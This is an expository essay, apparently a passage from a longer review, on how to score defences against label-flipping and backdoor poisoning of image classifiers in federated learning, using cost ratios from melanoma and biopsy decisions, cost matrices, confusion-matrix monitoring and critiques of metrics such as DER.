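*A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of such a rule. Ten experts each set the probability of malignancy above which they would remove a lesion. Applying these thresholds to an existing model, without retraining it, raised the share of melanomas marked for removal from 68.4% at a 50% threshold to 85.4% on average. The FedGT comparison uses each model's most probable class, so it may attribute to a defence an improvement that a better decision rule would provide without it. If w is high, a fairer test would apply the same cost-based rule to every model, including the undefended one.

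### How doctors weigh a missed melanoma

Medicine has a method for working out w from the decisions people are willing to make. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), and Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, explain it with the example of a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy. If he would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk, then at exactly 20% the two choices seem equally good to him. Out of five men like him, four would have an unneeded biopsy and one would have a cancer found. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. For a threshold probability t:

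cost ratio = (1 − t) / t

The method then scores a diagnostic model by its net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds gives the decision curve. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a ratio of 1, the ratio built into top-1 accuracy. Vickers and colleagues think few men would wait for a 50% risk, since this would make an unneeded biopsy as bad as a missed cancer.

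In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) take 2% to 20% as the relevant range of thresholds for melanoma.

| Biopsy if the risk of melanoma is at least | Unneeded biopsies as bad as one missed melanoma |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |

The study covered 603 suspicious lesions, 95 of them melanomas. All the patients had biopsies, but the dermatologists also recorded what they would have done after seeing an AI model's score. They would have avoided 171 unneeded biopsies and missed four melanomas, or about 43 biopsies avoided for each melanoma missed. That is an improvement if missing a melanoma is considered 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, but not if it is considered 49 times as bad.

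The ratio depends on the most doubtful lesion that a doctor would still remove, so it shouldn't be estimated from the average number of lesions removed for each melanoma found, which includes obvious melanomas. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Reflectance Confocal Microscopy for Suspect Lesions on Diagnostic Accuracy*, doctors removed 5.3 lesions per melanoma under standard care, which might suggest a ratio of about 4. With a special microscope, they removed only 3.0. They had better information, and there's no reason to think they cared less about missing a cancer.

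Counting one kind of error as modestly worse than another can change which model is better, even when neither has been attacked. Barata and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a version they had retrained using rewards and penalties set by dermatologists. On 1,511 test images, the original had the higher top-1 accuracy, with 298 errors against 333. But the retrained model recognised 79.5% of the 171 melanomas, compared with 61.4% for the original. It recognised 31 more melanomas and made 66 more errors on other lesions, so it is better if missing a melanoma is more than about 2.1 times as bad as another error.

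Balanced accuracy already gives a melanoma 2.8 times the weight of a mole, so the clinical ratios must be converted before they are applied to the FedGT results. Ratios of 4, 19 and 49 become w values of about 1.4, 6.7 and 17. The estimated-count variant would be best at the first two and FedGT-Δ at the third. This is only a rough guide, because the clinical ratio compares a missed melanoma with an unneeded biopsy, and many of the model's ordinary errors are neither. Mistaking a mole for a dermatofibroma probably does the patient no harm, but mistaking another skin cancer for a mole could do serious harm.

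### A cost for each kind of error

High stakes do not necessarily favour attack accuracy, even though a high w gives more weight to attacked errors. Misreading a melanoma as a benign keratosis counts as an ordinary error, but it is just as dangerous as misreading it as a mole. Misreading it as another cancer is usually less dangerous. Barata and colleagues treat removal as the best management for both melanoma and most basal cell carcinomas, so confusing the two would often lead to the same operation.

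The table shows how the cost of an error can reverse a ranking. It uses invented counts for two defences that leave a model with the same recall on 100 melanomas but different errors. The cost of 19 comes from a 5% biopsy threshold, and the cost of 2 is a guess.

| Melanomas classified as | Defence A | Defence B | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Mole (target) | 5 | 15 | 19 |
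| Benign keratosis | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Total cost | 475 | 305 | |

Defence A has an attack accuracy of 5%, compared with 15% for defence B. But 25 cancer patients are diagnosed with something harmless under defence A, and only 15 under defence B.

Using a single w also lets the trivial defence of never predicting the target class beat real defences. Deleting "deer" from the undefended CIFAR-10 model leaves no attacked errors and at most 3,188 others, which beats FedGT-Δ once w exceeds about 17. On the skin images with equal class weights, deleting "mole" beats all three real defences once w exceeds about 5.8. This happens because the formula doesn't take into account which label the model gives the melanomas instead.

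The remedy is a cost matrix, which has a separate cost for each cell of the confusion matrix. If n(i, j) is again the count in row i and column j of the confusion matrix, and c(i, j) is the cost of each such prediction, then:

total cost = sum over i and j of c(i, j) × n(i, j)

With eight classes, there are 56 kinds of error, and each needs a cost. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) reduces the number of costs to four by dividing the classes into a sensitive group and an insensitive one, such as malignant and benign tumours. The four costs are for errors within the sensitive group, errors within the insensitive group, mistaking a sensitive class for an insensitive one (the highest), and the reverse. For the skin images, every melanoma misclassified as harmless would then have the same high cost, whichever class the attacker was targeting.

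Some cases do not fit neatly into two groups. Marchetti and colleagues left 22 other skin cancers out of their decision curves because finding one of these by biopsy is not equivalent to biopsying a harmless lesion. Actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, is also hard to place in either group.

A detailed matrix can also be arbitrary. Zhuang and colleagues ranked the eight skin conditions from most severe (1) to least severe (8) and calculated the cost of each error as

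(rank of the predicted class / rank of the true class)²

before rescaling the results. Melanoma is 1, moles are 4 and benign keratosis is 8. Misreading a melanoma as a benign keratosis therefore costs 64, but misreading it as a mole costs only 16, although both leave a cancer untreated. Zhuang and colleagues describe the matrix as an example for their experiments and invite others to substitute their own.

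Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent starting points. In the cost matrix supplied with a widely used set of German loan data, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the customer would have repaid it, so the two refusals should have the same cost. The matrix counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost, but does not count the profit from lending to one as a benefit. Elkan recommends working with benefits instead, all measured from the position before the decision.

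### Disagreement about costs

One objection to weighting errors by cost is that people disagree about the costs. Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres (2021), in *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, describe clinicians' thresholds for intervening as personal, imprecise and inconsistent. Barata and colleagues had to collect separate thresholds and reward tables from each of their ten experts, and acknowledge that they did not ask any patients. A score such as top-1 accuracy seems to avoid these judgements.

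Every accuracy score implies a cost matrix. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* points out that the ordinary error rate assigns a cost of 0 to every correct prediction and 1 to every error. Attack accuracy assigns a cost of 1 to a single type of error and 0 to everything else. Balanced accuracy sets costs by how rare each class is in the test set. A researcher who uses one of these scores accepts its costs, usually without having to defend them.

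This reply shows that no score is neutral, but it leaves open which costs are right. Often the exact value isn't needed. Deacon and colleagues say that surveys and past decisions can provide a range, and that the exact value matters only if the ranking changes within it. On CIFAR-10, someone who sets w at 10 and someone who sets it at 50 would both choose FedGT-Δ over the other two defences. On the skin images, they might choose different defences.

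Larger disagreements do change the result. Zhuang and colleagues also built a matrix with the order of severity reversed, so that errors on harmless lesions had the highest cost. They made a version of their classifier for each matrix, and each version had the lowest cost under its own matrix. The version that gave harmless lesions the highest priority and cancers the lowest had the highest overall accuracy, so choosing by accuracy would have selected it.

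Each of the three defences in the CIFAR-10 comparison is best for some value of w, so a researcher who picks w after seeing the results can usually find one that favours their own method. Fixing a range in advance prevents this. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows results for thresholds from 5% to 95% but specifies beforehand that only 5% to 30% counts, which corresponds to cost ratios from 19 down to 2.3.

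### Attackers and human checks

Attackers choose which classes to confuse, so the errors they cause are unlikely to have an average cost. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible will maximise the cost of an error multiplied by the number of such errors the attack can add. With five malicious clients and no defence, the attack on skin images raised attack accuracy by 12.8 points, compared with 34.3 for the attack on horses. At a cost of 19 per melanoma and 1 per horse, the attack on skin images would still do about seven times as much harm per source-class image. Attackers are probably also more likely to target high-cost errors, so an operator who multiplies an average probability by an average cost will underestimate the risk. However, some attackers are interested in their own gain rather than in causing harm. Someone who wants to get a malicious program past a detector, for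 example, may gain much less than the victims lose.

A human check can make an attacked error less harmful, but how it changes w depends on which cases the person sees. In the systematic review *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, dermatologists correctly identified 78.6% of melanomas and 75.3% of other lesions. Suppose that, without a check, a missed melanoma would be 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, and that a dermatologist with these rates makes the final decision on the cases they review.

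| Cases the dermatologist reviews | Resulting cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Only those the model calls harmless | 4 |
| All | 16 |
| Only those the model calls melanoma | 77 |

Reviewing every case hardly changes the ratio, because the dermatologist corrects both kinds of error at similar rates. Reviewing only the suspected melanomas makes w much higher, because the dermatologist prevents most unneeded biopsies but never sees the melanomas that the model classified as moles. This would happen in a clinic that uses AI to decide which patients need to see a specialist.

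The table also assumes that the dermatologist's judgement is independent of the model's. In the experiment by Barata and colleagues, dermatologists recognised 62.4% of melanomas unaided, 69.4% with help from the original model and 83.9% with help from the retrained one. Neither model was poisoned, but if a good model can improve a doctor's judgement this much, a poisoned one might well make it worse. The evidence from Marchetti and colleagues is mixed. Dermatologists would still have biopsied two of the three melanomas to which the AI gave a low score, but they would have skipped the biopsy for 78% of all low-scoring lesions.

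## Scoring when the attacked class is unknown

Calculating attack accuracy requires knowing the source and target classes. An experimenter who launches the attack knows them, but a defender running a real system usually knows neither and has to look for signs of an attack across the whole confusion matrix.

### Searching the confusion matrix

With K classes, an attacker can choose among K × (K − 1) pairs of source and target classes. Order matters because misreading horses as deer is a different error from misreading deer as horses. Ten classes give 90 pairs, the eight skin conditions in ISIC2019 give 56, and 100 classes give 9,900. Each pair has its own cell in the confusion matrix and its own attack accuracy.

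The largest of these figures is an unreliable warning of an attack when the sample is small, because it is often high by chance. Suppose that a tester has ten images from each class, and that a clean model classifies 80% of images correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. Each of the 90 cells then has a true rate of 2.2%. A cell chosen in advance has a 2% chance of containing two or more errors, which would look like an attack accuracy of at least 20%, but there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the 90 cells contains that many.

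A larger test set removes most of this chance variation, but some classes are easy to confuse, as dogs and cats were for the clean model that Tolpegin and colleagues trained. The defender therefore has to compare each cell with the error rate it would have without poisoning, which requires a clean model or at least an earlier one that the defender trusts.

A statistical test can allow for the number of pairs. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes one for backdoors. It calculates a statistic for every pair of classes, estimates how much the statistic varies among pairs without a backdoor, and reports an attack if the largest value would be very unlikely by chance. If F(x) is the probability that an ordinary pair stays below x, and the N pairs are independent, then:

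P(largest value is at least x) = 1 − F(x)^N

Reporting an attack only when this probability is below 0.05 should give false alarms for 5% of clean classifiers. In the example above, a cell would need at least four errors, or an attack accuracy of 40%, to be reported as an attack. With 1,000 images per class, an attack accuracy of about 4% would be enough.

### How little ten images can show

Small samples can also hide an attack. If the true attack accuracy is a, the chance of seeing no attacked error among n source-class images is (1 − a)^n. After seeing none, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

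a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Source-class images, none misread as the target | Highest plausible rate, one cell chosen in advance | Highest plausible rate, allowing for 90 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.75% |

To show that an attack's success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 images of the source class with no errors caused by the attack. If any class could be the source, the tester needs that many from every class, which is about 3,000 labelled images for ten classes and 30,000 for 100.

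In the CIFAR-10 experiment, FedGT's server has only 100 images, and about ten of them are of horses. With three malicious clients and no defence, the final model misclassified 17.62% of horses as deer. At that rate, a sample of ten horses would contain no such errors about 14% of the time.

FedGT's tests use source recall, so the server needs to know the source class but not the target. If it doesn't know the source either, it could monitor the recall of every class, as Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest. It would then have ten figures per group to watch instead of 90, but each is noisy. If a clean model's true recall is 80% in every class, there is about a 28% chance that at least one class will score 50% or lower with ten images per class. Comparing groups on the same images removes some of this noise, because a horse that is hard to recognise is hard for every group's model.

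Rare classes are a bigger problem. Two of the skin conditions each make up about 1% of the data, so a random sample of 100 images contains about one of each. For each condition, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no images of it, in which case the server cannot monitor recall for that condition.

Against the untargeted attack, the server tested groups by their accuracy over all classes, which doesn't require knowing the source class. Those tests were wrong 2.29% of the time on MNIST, 4.58% on CIFAR-10 and 3.91% on the skin images, at most half the rates for the targeted attack. Using every image probably helped reduce the errors, although an untargeted attack also changes the models more.

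### Finding the attacked classes without test images

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues object in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) that a realistic validation set requires the server to know how the clients' data are distributed, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Their defence instead looks for the attacked classes in the clients' updates.

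The last layer of a classifier has one output, or neuron, for each class. During training, the error at the neuron for class i is

p_i − y_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to class i, and y_i is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. When the image is a horse, an honest client's training raises the probability of "horse" and lowers that of "deer". A malicious client's training does the opposite. Because they keep pulling in opposite directions, the errors at these two neurons stay large, while those at the other neurons shrink as the model improves. The server adds up the size of the changes at each neuron across all clients and takes the two largest as the suspected pair.

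Jebreel and colleagues tested the idea by training one client's model twice, once honestly and once with cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete updates differed in direction by only 0.41 degrees, but the parts for the cat and dog neurons differed by 115 degrees.

This method reduces the search from 90 cells to two, since it identifies the two classes involved but not which one is the source. However, classes that are naturally easy to confuse may also keep large errors. The server must see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

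*AntiFLipper* has each client report how many examples of each class it holds and how many of them the global model classifies correctly. The server combines these counts, giving more weight to clients it trusts. It uses them to identify malicious clients, but they could also reveal a class whose recall has fallen. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the recall estimate for each class would rest on thousands of images instead of ten, but it would probably be too high because the model has trained on those images.

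Malicious clients can also falsify their reports. In one test, 40% of the clients flipped their labels but calculated their reports from the original labels. AntiFLipper still caught them all when the classes were moderately uneven across clients, because it also checks the updates. When a few clients held most of each class, it caught only one of 24 attackers over three runs.

### Results for one pair of classes

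Xhemrishi and colleagues attacked one pair of classes in each dataset, so their CIFAR-10 results cover one pair out of 90. Other experiments suggest that such results may not apply to other pairs. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, even the ranking of pairs by fall in source recall changed with the number of attackers. The table gives this fall on Fashion-MNIST, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

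| Relabelling | 20% of clients malicious | 30% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Trouser as dress | 2.4 | 40.3 |
| Coat as shirt | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 9.8 | 19.9 |

A tester who tried the attack only on trousers, with 20% of clients malicious, would have concluded that it was almost harmless. How often a clean model confuses two classes doesn't reliably show which pairs are vulnerable either. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious, relabelling airplanes as birds cut airplane recall by 48.3 points and relabelling dogs as cats cut dog recall by 49.5, although the clean model confused dogs with cats more than ten times as often as airplanes with birds.

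In *Partner in Crime*, Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024) tested label flipping on every pair of source and target classes in three datasets. They compared it with their stronger version, BoTPA, which also partly relabels examples from other classes that resemble the source. On Fashion-MNIST, with 30% of clients malicious, ordinary label flipping reached an attack accuracy of 32.4% for one pair and 4.9% for another.

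The full spread is probably wider. Sun and colleagues chose those two pairs by the relative increase in attack accuracy that BoTPA produced. The first pair had the median increase and the second had the largest, so neither is necessarily an extreme case of ordinary label flipping. Relative increases also tend to be larger for pairs that start low. BoTPA raised the second pair's attack accuracy from 4.9% to 11.4%, a relative increase of 131%, and the first pair's from 32.4% to 40.6%, a relative increase of 25%. But the first pair rose by more percentage points, 8.2 against 6.5.

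### Attacks on a single image

An average can also hide large differences within a class. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks meant to make a model misclassify one test image. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The researchers chose 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes and attacked each one nine times, once for each wrong class. They repeated every attack in eight training runs.

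The 900 attacks had an average success rate of 78.94%. But 58.67% of them succeeded in all eight runs, 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time, and fewer than a quarter fell in between.

To predict which images are vulnerable without attacking them, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 passes through the data. For each image, they calculated the share of the resulting 4,000 predictions that were correct. Attacks on the 50 plane images with the highest shares succeeded 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the 50 with the lowest.

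One recommendation is to test attacks on the images that are hardest to target, and another is to protect the easiest ones first, for example by inspecting them manually or checking whether several models agree. The two recommendations fit different attackers. An attacker who needs one specific image misread may be stuck with a hard target, so success on easy images is little evidence about that threat. An attacker who needs only some image of a plane misread can pick the most vulnerable one, so the defender's worst case is the easiest image to attack. Testing a defence only on hard images would make it look better than it is, because many of those attacks would have failed without it.

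The prediction method has limits. Clean models already get some "vulnerable" images wrong, such as a car classified correctly less than 3% of the time. The method also works better on extreme cases than on ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, the correlation between the share of correct predictions and the attack's success was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the images predicted to be easiest to attack were sometimes the hardest. Xu and colleagues think their model had learned too little from the 500 training images in each class.

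Attack accuracy has the same problem. A score of 20% could mean that each source-class image has a one-in-five chance of being misclassified each time the model is retrained, or that the same fifth of the images are misclassified every time. Only results for individual images over several training runs can distinguish the two.

### The average, the worst pair and the costliest pair

An experimenter can avoid relying on one pair by attacking every pair in turn, but this takes a lot of compute. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, so five runs per pair would mean 450 training runs for each defence and each number of attackers. The experimenter must then reduce the 90 attack accuracies to one score.

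The table shows three ways to do this, using invented results for three defences and three skin conditions with equal numbers of test images. Misreading a melanoma as either harmless condition carries a penalty of 19, and any other error carries a penalty of 1.

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma as mole | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| Melanoma as keratosis | 4% | 12% | 4% |
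| Mole as melanoma | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Mole as keratosis | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| Keratosis as melanoma | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| Keratosis as mole | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| **Average over pairs** | **8%** | 12.5% | 15% |
| **Worst pair** | 24% | **16%** | 28% |
| **Costliest pair (cost per 100 source images)** | 266 | 304 | **95** |

Each score selects a different defence. The average favours A, the worst pair favours B and the costliest pair favours C.

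The average requires no knowledge of the attacker or of how harmful each error is, but it treats every pair as equally likely to be attacked. With ten classes, a defence could fail completely on one pair and add only 1.1 points to its average, even though an attacker who discovered that pair would use it every time.

Scoring by the worst pair accounts for such an attacker, again without weighing the harm of each error. But the highest of 90 noisy results is partly due to chance, so the experimenter should repeat the worst few attacks with new training runs before reporting a figure. The worst pair may also be a harmless error, like misreading keratoses as moles in the example.

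Scoring a defence on the most harmful pair of classes requires rating the harm of each error, but those ratings depend on how the model is used, not on what the attacker plans. Before any attack, a hospital can decide that missed melanomas matter most. It then watches only a few cells instead of 56, which reduces the false-alarm problem and lets it spend its labelling budget on melanomas. However, an attacker seeking personal gain may want an error that the hospital considers minor.

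### What top-1 accuracy gains by needing less information

Top-1 accuracy requires no list of suspected pairs and no weights for different errors, but the labelled images and predictions used to calculate it also give the complete confusion matrix. The advantage of top-1 accuracy is that the defender watches one figure instead of 90, and so doesn't have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms.

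That advantage is small compared with the dilution of the attack's effect across the whole test set. Take the clean model from the start of this section, with ten equal classes and 80% accuracy, and suppose an attack turns some correct predictions for one class into attacked errors. The defender knows the normal value of every score but not which class was attacked. The table gives the approximate chance of noticing the attack when each threshold is set to give false alarms at most 5% of the time.

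| Score watched | 100 test images, attack accuracy up 40 points | 10,000 test images, attack accuracy up 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 20% | 35% |
| Lowest recall of any class | 38% | 90% |
| Largest error cell | 67% | Over 99% |

Searching all 90 cells works best in both cases, even with the stricter threshold. With 100 classes and 10,000 images, the search would cover 9,900 cells but still detect a 5-point rise about 60% of the time. Testing top-1 accuracy would detect it about 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

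The comparison favours the confusion matrix by assuming that the defender knows the normal rate for every cell, which a real defender may not. The normal top-1 accuracy is easier to find, from an earlier version of the model or from published results. A drop in top-1 accuracy is therefore a useful sign of general damage, but a normal value is weak evidence that no targeted attack has succeeded.

A defender can't tell the cause of a low top-1 accuracy either. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with five attackers, the FedGT-Δ model had lower top-1 accuracy than the undefended one, although FedGT-Δ had stopped almost the whole attack.

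## Ways to combine the two scores

Readers of a paper that reports both attack accuracy and top-1 accuracy must still choose a defence. They could apply a cost ratio, but papers rarely state one, and most papers use a simpler rule. Four such rules do not all rank the same defence first when applied to the CIFAR-10 results that Xhemrishi and colleagues obtained with five malicious clients.

### Ranking only when one defence is better on both

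Under the most cautious rule, one defence ranks above another only if it is better on one score and at least as good on the other. Economists call this a Pareto comparison.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Top-1 accuracy | Better on both scores than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.40% | 78.12% | None |
| RFA | 25.16% | 79.67% | No defence |
| FedGT, estimated count | 18.62% | 79.54% | No defence |
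| FedGT-Δ | 5.32% | 76.53% | None |

The rule settles only two of the six possible pairs. It ranks RFA and the estimated-count variant above no defence, but it does not rank the three defences against each other or FedGT-Δ against no defence.

Comparing defences on both scores assumes only that fewer attacked errors and fewer errors overall are both good. A defence that wins on both therefore has the lower cost at every cost ratio of 1 or more. But a defence that no rival beats on both scores isn't necessarily the best at any ratio. If the estimated-count variant had a top-1 accuracy of 78.5%, neither RFA nor FedGT-Δ would beat it on both scores, but at every ratio at least one of them would have a lower cost.

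Pareto comparison works better when one defence is clearly good or when many are weak. On the skin images, the estimated-count variant beat all its rivals on both scores with one to four attackers. Song and colleagues tested six ways to repair a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100, and comparing the methods on ASR and overall accuracy eliminates NAD, ANP and D3. All three remain eliminated when worst-class loss is added as a third score.

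The rule can't eliminate the trivial defence of never predicting the target class, because no rival can improve on its attack accuracy of 0%.

### Capping attack accuracy

A second rule is to set a maximum attack accuracy and choose the defence with the highest top-1 accuracy among those that pass. Song and colleagues used a 10% cap on attack success rate to choose between versions of the same repair method, such as models with different numbers of neurons removed. If no version passed, they recorded a failure instead of accepting the least bad one. Fine-tuning and NAD both failed against the Input-Aware attack on all three datasets because no version met the cap.

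In the CIFAR-10 experiment, only FedGT-Δ passes a 10% cap, so it wins whatever its top-1 accuracy. Other caps give other winners:

| Cap on attack accuracy | Real defences that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | FedGT-Δ | FedGT-Δ |
| 20% | FedGT-Δ, estimated count | Estimated count |
| 30% | All three | RFA |

This rule treats every attack accuracy below the cap as equally acceptable. At a cap of 20%, the estimated-count variant wins because its top-1 accuracy is 3 points higher than FedGT-Δ's, although it lets through 3.5 times as many attacked errors. The rule makes sense if there is a real limit, such as a rate of missed cancers above which a hospital would not use the model, but otherwise the cap is arbitrary.

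A single cap also doesn't suit every pair of classes. On the skin images, a 10% cap would reject every defence and the model trained without attackers, which misclassified 25.87% of melanomas as moles. On MNIST, the undefended model would pass with five attackers, because it misclassified only 3.15% of ones as sevens. Capping the increase in attack accuracy over an unattacked model avoids this problem. With a cap of 10 points, the winners are FedGT-Δ on CIFAR-10, the estimated-count variant on the skin images and RFA on MNIST.

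The trivial defence passes any cap on attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it would probably lose to FedGT-Δ on top-1 accuracy. But if nobody had tested FedGT-Δ, the trivial defence would win because it would be the only candidate with attack accuracy below 10%.

### Capping the loss of accuracy

The third rule works the other way round. It excludes any defence that loses more than a fixed amount of top-1 accuracy, then chooses the lowest attack accuracy among the rest. The result depends on the model from which the tester measures the loss. With a cap of two points, each real defence wins once:

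| Reference model | Its top-1 accuracy | Lowest accuracy allowed | Real defences that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, five attackers | 80.54% | 78.54% | RFA, estimated count | Estimated count |
| No defence, no attackers | 81.66% | 79.66% | RFA | RFA |
| No defence, five attackers | 78.12% | 76.12% | All three | FedGT-Δ |

RFA's win in the second row is unreliable. It passes by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000, and the estimated-count variant fails by 0.12 points. Both margins are much smaller than the variation between runs.

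As with attack accuracy, the oracle is the fairest reference for a defence that removes clients, and the unattacked model is a stricter one. If the reference is the attacked model, the test gets easier as the attack does more damage. In the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy without a defence was 49.07%, so a defence could pass with 47.07%.

Research on backdoors usually measures a defence's loss of accuracy relative to the attacked model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show that this can be misleading. They found that *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, trains the models for three of its sixteen attacks without the normal reduction in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end. This leaves the models less accurate than they could be. A defence that involves further training then raises their accuracy, so its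 measured loss is negative.

To confirm the cause, they trained models with the same recipes but too little poison to create a working backdoor. They then applied three defences (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD) and changed only the learning-rate schedule.

| Training recipe | Learning rate | Accuracy before the defence | Average loss from the defences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never reduced (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
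| WaNet | Reduced | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Reduced (original) | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never reduced | 91.09% | −2.08 |

A negative loss means that accuracy rose. These models had no backdoor to remove, so the gains came from correcting poor training. Xu, Xu and Zhu read 48 papers on backdoor defences in full, and two of those papers relied on results with this flaw to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy.

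The choice of reference doesn't change how defences rank within one attack, because they all start from the same model, but it does change which of them pass a cap, and it distorts comparisons between attacks. Xu, Xu and Zhu recommend also running each defence on an otherwise identical unpoisoned model and reporting how much accuracy that model loses. I-BAU lost 3.85 points on the model with a BadNets backdoor and 5.70 points on its unpoisoned twin, so the usual measurement understated the accuracy lost when there is no attack.

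When there are few classes, a cap on lost accuracy usually excludes the trivial defence of deleting one. With 100 equally sized classes, however, deleting one lowers top-1 accuracy by at most 1 point, so the trivial defence passes a two-point cap measured from the attacked model and wins with an attack accuracy of 0%.

### The defence effectiveness rating

The fourth rule combines both scores into one number. Backdoor researchers often use the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and *BackdoorBench* adopted:

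DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

Both falls are fractions, measured from the attacked model without a defence. A rating of 1 means that ASR fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Zhu and colleagues report that the ABL defence lowered the ASR of the Blended attack from 97.71% to 0.10%, and accuracy from 93.44% to 74.31%. The rating is therefore (0.9761 − 0.1913 + 1) / 2 = 0.892, which matches their published figure.

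The table applies DER to the CIFAR-10 experiment, with attack accuracy in place of ASR. The last column shows a simpler composite, attack accuracy plus top-1 error (the share of all test images that the model gets wrong).

| Defence | DER (higher is better) | Attack accuracy + top-1 error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.500 | 60.3 |
| RFA | 0.566 | 45.5 |
| FedGT, estimated count | 0.599 | 39.1 |
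| Never predicting "deer" | At least 0.642 | At most 31.9 |
| FedGT-Δ | 0.657 | 28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.673 | 23.2 |

FedGT-Δ is the best real defence by both composites, but the trivial defence beats RFA and the estimated-count variant.

DER can rate a defence that makes the model useless above no defence at all. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the BadNets model had an accuracy of 91.82% and an ASR of 93.79%. Suppose a defence made this model give every image the same label, and that label was not the target class. With ten classes of equal size, accuracy would fall to 10% and ASR to 0%. The DER would be 0.56, which is higher than the rating for leaving the model alone.

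Another problem with the two max terms is that a defence gets no credit for raising accuracy. Zhu and colleagues justify the terms by saying that a defence rarely increases accuracy or ASR, but in their own main CIFAR-10 results, four of the nine defences raised average accuracy across the ten attacks. The accuracy term also concealed the flaw in the benchmark. Xu, Xu and Zhu found that it hid such gains in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for the badly trained models, but in none of the 25 results for a group of well-trained ones.

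Ratings for different attacks aren't comparable either, because the highest possible DER depends on how well the attack works without a defence:

highest DER = (1 + ASR without a defence) / 2

For the attack on horses, the limit is 0.692. For the weak attack on handwritten 1s, it is 0.516, so even a perfect defence would seem barely better than no defence.

Researchers still use DER, sometimes to tune a defence as well as to report results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor and sets the detection threshold at the value that gives the highest DER, so the rating's implicit weights help determine how the defence behaves.

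### The weight hidden in an equal sum

Adding attack accuracy and top-1 error seems to treat them equally, but it gives an attacked error far more weight than any other error. None of the papers on DER states this weight; the derivation here uses only the definitions of the two scores. Let N be the number of test images, p the source class's share of them, A the number of attacked errors and O the number of other errors. Then:

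attack accuracy + top-1 error = A / (p × N) + (A + O) / N = [(1 + 1/p) × A + O] / N

Each attacked error therefore counts 1 + 1/p times as much as any other error, so the implied cost ratio is:

w = 1 + 1/p

| Source class's share of the test set | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% (ten equal classes) | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 |

DER has the same implied ratio when it uses attack accuracy and the max terms have no effect, because halving a score and adding a constant do not change how defences rank.

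This weight depends on how many images of each class the dataset contains, not on how harmful the error is. Mistaking a horse for a deer would count 11 times as much as another error in CIFAR-10, and about 101 times as much in a dataset with 100 equally sized classes. Suppose a defence lowers attack accuracy by 5 points and top-1 accuracy by 4 points on 10,000 images. The sum improves by 1 point in both datasets. With ten classes, the model makes 50 fewer attacked errors but 400 more errors overall, or 8 more for each attacked error avoided. With 100 classes, it makes only 5 fewer attacked errors and still 400 more errors overall, or 80 more for each attacked error avoided.

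A researcher who has chosen a cost ratio can build it into the composite by weighting attack accuracy:

score = top-1 error + (w − 1) × p × attack accuracy

This equals the total cost divided by the number of test images, so it gives the same ranking as the cost formula.

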